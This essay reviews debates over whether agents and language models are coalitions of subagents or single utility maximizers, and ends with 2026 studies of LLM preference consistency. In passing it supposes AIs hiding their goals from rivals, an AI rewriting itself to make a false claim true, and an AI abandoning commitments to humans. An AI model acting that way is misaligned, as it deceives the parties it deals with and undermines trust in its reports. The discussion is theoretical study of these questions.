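Suppose Alice and Bob have one cake that they can't cut, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Giving it to either of them scores √(1 × 0) = 0. Tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of ½, for a score of √(½ × ½) = ½. The coalition therefore strictly prefers the toss to either result, which no expected utility maximizer can do.

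Garrabrant's own example is a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and since Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns of a job in California that he has an 80% chance of getting. He would love California, while Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They decide to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob already does so well out of the plan. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit his story:

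| Plan | Alice | Bob | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 2.45 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 4.47 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 4.25 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 4.15 |

Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed the couple's preference between them, which independence forbids.

The usual objection is that someone could now exploit them for money. Suppose the job falls through and they are about to leave for Atlanta, when a stranger offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. If they prefer Boston to Atlanta, they will pay for something they could have chosen for free. Garrabrant answers that they will refuse because they are updateless, meaning that they still give weight to possibilities they now know didn't happen. They go to Atlanta in exchange for the 80% chance Bob had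 of something wonderful. In Garrabrant's account, they keep to this policy even if they never discussed it, as long as they would have agreed to it had they thought ahead.

One critic thought the couple could be an ordinary maximizer whose outcomes include more than a city. If "Atlanta after no job offer" and "Atlanta after a job offer" are different outcomes, the couple can value them differently without violating any axiom. But the outcome must also include how likely the offer was. After no offer, the couple would go to Atlanta if the chance had been 80%, but to Boston if it had been 10%, because the utilities in the table then make Boston the better fallback (2.72 against 2.35). Adding such details to outcomes can always preserve the axiom, but if outcomes may include anything, no behaviour can violate it.

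*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay, makes a more general case for Garrabrant's reply. It starts from a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond: if an agent always carries out its plans, and at each step considers only what can still happen, its preferences must obey independence. An agent that keeps to its plans but doesn't consider only what can still happen can break the axiom safely, because it never makes the switch that a money pump relies on. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice.

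Thornley, commenting on the essay, raised a dilemma from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. If the couple still prefer Boston when the job falls through, they act against their own preferences by going to Atlanta. If they have come to prefer Atlanta, they have changed their preferences instead of defending them. The essay's author replied that a resolute agent's preferences were always about the whole plan, so they haven't changed. This answer works better for Garrabrant's couple than for the essay's main example, an agent that maximizes the long-run growth of its wealth. As another commenter pointed out, an ordinary maximizer of the logarithm of wealth would make many of the same choices, so it isn't clear that the essay's agent breaks independence.

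A coalition can therefore reject independence without becoming exploitable, as long as it sticks to its plans. That is harder for two people than for one, because Bob has good reason to reopen the question once he hears there is no job.

Geometric averaging has a separate problem for a scale-free theory. Adding a constant to one subagent's utilities can change the ranking of options, so someone has to choose a zero point. Nash bargaining sets zero at what each party would get without a deal. But if two coalitions bargain with each other, each also subtracts its own no-deal score, and the result can differ from what their members would have chosen as one large coalition.

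### Mergers and trust

The dispute came up again in the comments on Ngo's 2025 post. One reader argued that two merging AIs would want to reach the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which neither AI can be made better off without making the other worse off. Bargaining would determine which point they reach, but at every point the merged agent would maximize some weighted sum of their utilities.

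We can see why by plotting every pair of expected utilities available to Alice and Bob, with hers on the horizontal axis and his on the vertical. Because they can toss coins to choose between options, these points form a convex region, one with no dents. Through any point on its upper right edge there is a straight line with the whole region on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights on their two utilities. If the point is on a curved part of the edge, they can build the maximizer with those weights. If it is on a flat part, as with the single cake, they may have to toss a coin to decide which maximizer to build.

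Garrabrant's coin toss is therefore also on the frontier. A maximizer with equal weights would accept the toss but give up nothing to get it, whereas Alice and Bob might refuse to merge without it. Wei Dai had already pointed out in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) that two AIs that are rational by the standard theory may be willing to merge only into an AI that is not rational by that theory.

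Ngo replied with the example of a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the decisions, they will sometimes work against each other and fall short of the frontier. They could reach it by making one spouse a dictator who takes the other's wishes into account, but nothing would then make her keep doing so. He thinks most couples would rather share power and accept the waste, as democratic countries do. He considers only mergers that existing agents can build by consulting one another, and thinks such agents need a standard of rationality other than the frontier. The reply develops his question in *Coalitional agency* about whether coalitions approximate ideal bargaining when agreements are hard to specify or enforce.

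Another reader answered with a procedure that doesn't need a dictator who keeps her word, which Dai and Tim Freeman had proposed years earlier. Two AIs jointly supervise building a successor, so that both can check its code, and then hand over their resources and shut down. They can also program the successor so that if one AI fails to hand over its share, the successor acts as the other AI would. That way, neither risks anything by going first.

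Ngo accepted that AIs could verify each other's preferences by reading code that contains an explicit utility function, but not if they were neural networks that nobody can interpret. Even with explicit utilities, he thought an AI could cheat by claiming that it gets furious without cake, then rewriting itself to make the claim true. The other AI would check the code and find that the claim was true.

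The reader suggested that each side could work out the other's original goals from records of its training, or from its own simulations. Ngo doubted this, because AIs would get better at hiding their goals as their rivals got better at finding them. The reader then proposed that AIs might learn to reveal their internals to each other verifiably. The reader noted that during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each left some of the other's spies in place, so that if a radar gave a false alarm, a spy could confirm that no attack was under way. This explains why AIs might want to be transparent, but two neural networks would still need a way to read each other's internals.

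Both sides accept the geometry of the frontier. If subagents can enforce contracts, learn each other's real utilities and foresee the choices they will face, Wentworth and Lorell's argument holds and the subagents should merge into a maximizer. Ngo denies that real agents can count on any of these conditions. Enforcement and honesty are practical problems that better technology might solve, at least for AIs that can inspect each other's code. Foresight is harder because Ngo's agents keep learning new concepts, and a weighted sum cannot rank outcomes to which the subagents have not yet assigned utilities.

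### The random leader

Cole Wyeth, a critic of coalitional agency, thought a coalition like Garrabrant's would be unstable because the subagents might pick a leader at random. The leader would then pursue its own goals as an ordinary maximizer. Ngo answered that picking a leader at random is very far from the Pareto frontier.

Whether a coalition has reason to avoid letting one randomly chosen leader decide everything depends on how much its subagents' priorities differ. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about where to live and how to spend their money. Alice values getting her way at 9 on the house and 1 on the money, and Bob values getting his at 1 on the house and 9 on the money. If a coin flip picks who decides both questions, each expects ½ × 10 = 5. If Alice chooses the house and Bob controls the money, each gets 9. But if both of them valued each question at 5, a random leader and a split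 would both give them 5, so the coalition would have no reason to avoid a leader.

Ngo's answer therefore works against a random leader when subagents care about different things, as they usually would, but not against a single maximizer. An agent maximizing the sum of the subagents' utilities would also give each question to whoever cares more about it, for a total of 18 instead of 10.

Ngo accepts that coalitions and ideal maximizers converge in the limit, which he places at the point where agents can plan in the real world as precisely as the program Stockfish plans in chess. He thinks that point is well beyond superintelligence. Before then, he expects even agents much smarter than humans to be better described as coalitions. He concedes that coalitions can collapse, as countries sometimes fall into dictatorship, but says that countries that do so tend to be overtaken by those that don't.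 One reader replied that democracies have led the world only since about the 18th century and may lose that lead once AI can do most people's work.

### Competition from agents that merge easily

Even if coalitions can survive on their own, they may lose to agents that join forces more easily. A reader of the 2025 post worried that, if maximizers merge easily, humans and human-aligned AIs will feel pressure to become maximizers too, either to join the winning group or to defend against it. They would probably do this before they understood what their utility functions should be.

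Ngo at first doubted that AIs with explicit utility functions would be competitive enough for this to matter, but then thought of cases that support the worry. Companies can merge partly because they have a fairly simple goal, shareholder value. Royal marriages could unite countries because the monarchs' interests stood in for the messier interests of their people. If a small council ended up controlling advanced AI, a dictator could join in exchange for a seat, while a democracy might be torn over giving its current leader so much power. He concluded that how easily agents can merge depends less on whether they are maximizers than on whether others can easily understand their goals, and agreed that he is looking for a way to get the benefits of simple goals without the usual drawbacks.

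When the reader asked why he was optimistic, Ngo replied that the universe is large enough for plenty of deals that benefit everyone. He added that most existing agents don't want their goals simplified, so they have a reason to coordinate against competition that would force this on them. The size of the universe didn't persuade another commenter, who gave most weight to views on which twice the resources are twice as good. But he didn't think competition would require simpler goals. He argued that an AI could keep humans alive and give them resources later, a simple instruction that refers to whatever humans turn out to want without having to spell it out.

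Ngo also proposed a "generational contract", in which more powerful agents would keep devoting some of their resources to the values of their weaker ancestors, so that each generation has less reason to fight the next. Even an agent with very simple goals might keep the contract if it expects to be the weaker party one day. The idea extends the appeal to symmetry in *Coalitional agency* from past and future selves to separate agents, and it has the same weakness. A generation has a reason to keep the contract only if its successors' behaviour depends on its own. An AI that expected no stronger successor, or that had some other way to control its successors, would lose nothing by breaking the contract with humans.

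## Are minds and trained models built from subagents?

Whether subagents would merge into a maximizer matters only if minds and AI models contain subagents. Ngo believes they do. Shard theory, an account of how learning forms values, also describes minds as made of smaller parts, but it does not count most of these parts as agents. Wyeth doubts that capable agents need such parts.

### Shard theory

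Quintin Pope and Alex Turner (then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI) set out shard theory in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). They argue that human values are shards, which are influences on decisions that people learn through reward and that are active only in some contexts. They give the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in her brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. Such thoughts gradually form a friendship shard.

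Pope and Turner also describe a baby who likes juice. At first the baby only has a reflex to grab and drink juice in front of it. Later it has a rough model of the room, including things it can't see. One day it happens to turn around, finds the juice and drinks it, so the reward also strengthens turning around when there is juice behind it. After many such episodes the baby can make crude plans, because it has learned which movements bring juice into view.

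Other shards grow at the same time, such as one for being near friendly adults. A baby that keeps turning back and forth between the juice and an adult gets neither, so it learns to settle on one plan. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding, in which the juice shard raises the probability of plans that lead to juice. This is similar to Ngo's auction, but they say that shards "are not full subagents" and that most of them optimize only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat does.

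Turner expected AI models to develop shards too. He predicted that an agent trained on mazes with a red exit always somewhere on the right might learn two separate habits, going right and going to red things. It could follow either one competently, depending on what it saw. An agent whose only goal was to reach the exit would search for it everywhere. He later reported evidence of several such shards in a maze-solving network.

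In March 2024, Ngo complained that shard theory was "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He thought it mostly restated a common view among machine learning researchers, that neural networks are just sets of heuristics. He was interested in the range between a heuristic and an agent. Simple heuristics might combine into subagents, and those into larger subagents that pursue goals more and more deliberately. Ordinary concern for other people, for example, could grow through value systematization into a utilitarian subagent. He argued that the theory's advocates were so keen to reject the expected utility maximizer that they ignored how agents emerge from shards.

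Another commenter had similarly complained that shard theory starts with simple rules, such as going to a diamond when one is nearby, and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate with each other, but explains little about the stages in between. The commenter thought the theory had reproduced, inside the agent's head, the unsolved problem of how a bag of heuristics becomes a rational agent.

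Turner agreed that the gap was substantial. He told Ngo that he wasn't ignoring the question and had once written about it in some detail, but had burned out before getting past the introductory material and turned to experiments instead. He also thought Ngo's summary missed the point because, in his view, shard theory is about how interlocking heuristics gradually build up intelligence.

Ngo's own proposal has the same gap. A subagent that trades in a prediction market or bids in an auction already has beliefs and goals, so these mechanisms can't explain how a heuristic acquires them.

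Shard theory and Ngo's theory both start from learned heuristics that compete to influence a plan, and neither requires training to produce a single utility function. They differ over how agent-like the parts become, and perhaps over whether the strongest part wins. Lawrence Chan's summary of shard theory includes the thesis that the more agentic shards will seize power, and one reader wondered whether the theory would still apply after that. Ngo expects weaker subagents to keep some influence by bargaining.

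### Capable agents without subagents

Wyeth was responding to remarks Ngo made at a conference, including the claim that AIXI is irrelevant to understanding agency. AIXI is an idealised mathematical agent that considers every computable model of its environment, favours simple models that fit the evidence, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but many theorists treat it as the standard that real agents approximate.

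He first objected that if every agent consists of subagents, the division never ends, and even a lump of material might count as a coalition of cooperating molecules. Ngo replied that the division stops at subagents whose domains are so simple that they hardly need new concepts. A subagent for picking up a cup plans about a second ahead, so it makes little difference whether we call it a heuristic or a planner. Ngo is willing to call it a maximizer with a very narrow goal. It might assign 1 to picking up the cup in the next second, 0 to failing and −10 to knocking it over. This answers the objection, but the agents at the bottom then differ in kind from all the others, so the theory is scale-free only above a certain level.

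Wyeth also gave examples of useful agents with no subagents. One is a basic chess engine, which searches through possible moves and scores positions with a fixed formula. It fits Ngo's exception for simple domains. Another is a computable approximation of AIXI, which keeps its beliefs entirely separate from its reward and has learned a wide variety of games from scratch. This example is harder for Ngo to explain, although learning small games requires inventing far fewer concepts than acting in the world does.

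Wyeth thinks an agent's parts count as subagents only if they are big enough to negotiate over different objectives and their compromise decides what the agent does. His best example is the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms. Some form the float and others sting prey, digest it or reproduce, and none can survive alone. The colony works so well that an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as one animal. Wyeth concludes that the members of a tight coalition turn into gears in a larger machine. He adds, crediting Garrabrant, that a kidney looks less like an agent than a single cell does, so agency can vanish at one level of an organism and reappear at the next.

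The members of a man o' war, however, all grow from one fertilized egg and can't reproduce at each other's expense, so their interests align. Nothing similar aligns a person's career ambitions with their family loyalties. The example shows that parts can lose their separate goals under the right conditions, but not whether learned values meet those conditions.

Wyeth's last examples came from machine learning. The best reinforcement learning agents aren't ten agents joined together, and he thought that mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of input to only a few of their many smaller networks, or experts, weren't worth using. Many leading open models now use this design, so he seems to have been wrong about that. But the experts are parts of one network trained towards a single objective, so the models' success is weak evidence for Ngo's view. Ngo declined to argue about the examples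 from biology and machine learning because he thought his intuitions and Wyeth's were too far apart.

The human mind is a disputed example too. Kulveit expects the first artificial general intelligence to be composite in roughly the way a human mind is. One of his readers replied that a mind is modelled "very poorly" as several agents, and that the idea has always been more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The reader accepted that people can describe a mind this way but thought the description was of little use.

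### Different concepts, different goals

Ngo's main argument for subagents is that realistic agents can't fit everything they know into one set of concepts. Suppose one subagent has devised a clever and convoluted plan. Another can't criticize the plan on the plan's own terms, but its heuristics suggest that the plan will fail. Ngo wants a decision procedure in which this warning can stop the plan. Forcing both subagents into a single framework would tend to lose something one of them thought important, as often happens when political factions unite. Only an agent that could foresee nearly every consequence could safely ignore such warnings, so he thinks coalitions and ideal maximizers converge only at extreme levels of ability.

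Wyeth agreed that an agent may need several incompatible models, but saw no reason for the models to compete. A weather forecaster can compare the predictions of several models without the models having goals of their own. Ngo's argument is therefore stronger as a case for multiple models than for multiple goals. He could answer that goals consist of concepts, so different concepts lead to different goals. But a single agent could still use several models to pursue one goal.

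Wyeth then asked whether Ngo was only making a claim about internal structure, and whether coalitions were just a robust way to act approximately like an agent with beliefs and goals. Ngo said no. He thinks nobody yet knows what acting "approximately" like such an agent means in realistic settings, because the standard theory describes agents that can't learn new concepts.

He had developed this complaint in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, a post from October 2024. Bayesians hold that an ideal reasoner assigns probabilities to propositions, each of which is either true or false, and updates them on evidence. Ngo thinks we should reason with whole models instead, and allow degrees of truth. For example, "the Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it implies that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, which is absurd because it rules out mountains. It makes more sense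 to ask how close the spherical model as a whole is to the truth, and what it is useful for.

His other example concerns evidence. One bit of evidence rules out half the possibilities. For instance, learning that a stranger is male gives you about one bit on whether he is called Mark. If every PhD in fundamental physics had contributed one bit towards unifying quantum physics and general relativity, physicists would have finished long ago, since a thousand bits can pick out one possibility from 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Most of their work goes into constructing models, which Bayesianism barely covers. Ngo therefore regards Bayesianism as a special case that applies when someone has already built all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one is true. AIXI avoids the problem by starting with every computable model, but he thinks this is too far from what a realistic agent could do to be an ideal of thinking.

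A critic answered that degrees of truth don't help. Whether "large" applies to something depends on which of several meanings the speaker intends, and a single number between 0 and 1 loses that information. A Bayesian model can include uncertainty about what the speaker meant. The critic accepted that Bayesianism doesn't explain how to build such models, but denied that it makes building them harder.

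Wyeth later partly changed his mind, mostly after talking to Ngo and Demski and reading a thesis by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg. Bayesian theory usually assumes that the true hypothesis is among those an agent considers, and he became less confident that this can ever be the case for an agent inside our universe. He now sees Bayesian learning as one good way among several to combine experts' advice, and sees advantages in methods whose experts know only about part of the world, such as Garrabrant induction. That brings him closer to Ngo's picture of beliefs, but he remains unconvinced that coalitional agency is the right direction. These views are consistent, because experts can contribute predictions without having goals of their own.

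### Individuals, companies and selection

Another reader accepted that agents might benefit from acting like coalitions, but thought Ngo was wrong to place the coalition inside the agent. An individual agent could choose which other agents, or even which computations, to listen to, and commit in advance to how it would use their output. It could then do whatever a coalition of them would endorse without containing them as parts.

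Ngo compared this to the idea that economists don't need the concept of a company, because individuals could sign separate contracts with one another. But one HR policy is easier to describe than a separate agreement between every two employees, and the policy leads to things like office politics that are hard to see in a theory of individuals. He also expects agents that listen to each other to form clusters, and thinks calling something an individual already means picking out such a cluster. The reader replied that nobody would define individuals as companies, or say that only companies have agency. Ngo's analogy shows why a theory should include coalitions, but the reader is right that it doesn't show every agent is a coalition.

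The objection that selection works differently at different levels applies to planning as well as cooperation. One reader suggested that agents plan about as far ahead as selection allows, so a company can make ten-year investments if no competitor could bankrupt it within ten years. But selection alone can't explain how millions of people build a country and start a space program. The reader thought that above a certain level of intelligence, agents extend their values towards everyone, which would make that level special. A scale-free theory could let the strength of selection vary between levels, much as one theory of gases covers different temperatures. Ngo's sketch has no such variable, so it can't predict which groups will stay together.

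### What language models' choices reveal

Researchers have since tested how consistently language models choose, but the results are only indirect evidence about whether the models are built from subagents. A model whose choices fit a single utility function could still have subagents, because subagents bound by a contract can act like a single maximizer. Inconsistent choices don't prove that a model has subagents, since noise can also make a single agent inconsistent.

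The best-known evidence for a single utility function comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then assumed that each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) with random variation σ²(x), so that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

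where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and each has a variance of ½, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. In the only part of the study that looked inside the models, the researchers could predict the utilities from internal activations with a simple linear formula. This suggests that the models represent how much they favour an outcome, but a coalition that had agreed on a weighted sum would also need to represent the total.

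The rankings are less stable when the task changes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models similar choices while they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or with no task at all. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. For example, a model might treat two lives in one region as equal to one in another, then treat five as equal to one when the context changed. In a related test on rankings of countries, the most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to context, and mixture-of-experts models showed no distinctive pattern.

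Shard theory would predict such shifts, since it holds that context determines which values are active. But a vlog script is written in the user's voice, so the model may just be writing what a vlogger would plausibly prefer. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found that no single utility function could reproduce six models' judgments about flights, apartments and hotels. Those judgments were also about what another person would want, so they may not reflect the models' own preferences.

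A stable ranking of outcomes may not motivate a model either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Blind judges preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Work done under a direct instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models had room to improve. This is evidence against treating the fitted utilities as goals that drive a model in every context, but it isn't evidence that other goals do.

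Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a model's choices look like draws from several rankings, which is closer to a coalition. With one ranking and the same random noise on every item, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Seven open-weight models broke this rule more than such noise could explain. Noise that differs between items can also break the rule, but it can't produce cycles like the one GPT-OSS 20B showed in a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit. The model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

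A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But mixtures also appeared in questions of fact. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of US cities, Denver came third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. These rankings presumably don't reflect different goals for Denver's population, so a mixture isn't enough to establish separate goals. Chawla and colleagues say they aren't making a claim about mechanisms.

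A newer study, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), points the other way. It tested five models on 12 sets of moral vignettes each. The choices followed a single ranking of moral principles in 36 of the 60 cases, but no model's choices fit a mixture of rankings in most of its sets. Choices can follow one ranking without fitting any mixture. If a model picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, any mixture of rankings that explains those choices must put A above C at least 80% of the time. A model that picks A over C only 60% of the time still follows the order A, B, C, but no mixture can explain its choices. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so it remains unclear how common mixtures are.

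Inconsistency also shows up in models' mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. They defined incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0 and one whose errors cancel out on average scores 1. They sampled at least 30 answers per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, coding tasks and safety tests. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors were, even among attempts at the same question. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but no more coherent on the hardest ones, and sometimes less.

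This is evidence against the idea that scale alone makes a model pursue one goal consistently. It isn't evidence that the model is a coalition of subagents, because noise that builds up over many steps would have the same effect, and well-organized subagents might make very consistent decisions. Hägele and colleagues didn't investigate the mechanism, and most of their tasks had a known right answer, so they couldn't detect hidden goals.

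The finding most favourable to Ngo comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), which reports that models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason through something like a debate between perspectives with different personalities and expertise. When the researchers rewarded base models only for accuracy, conversational behaviour increased without any instruction to converse, and models first trained on dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues. Wyeth had expected optimization to turn subagents into gears, but here it increased what looks like internal disagreement. The voices could still be one agent's technique for checking its work, as a person might argue both sides of a question on paper. To show that they are subagents in Ngo's sense, researchers would have to find that a voice keeps its own goals across tasks, and that suppressing it inside the network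 shifts the model's choices away from those goals.
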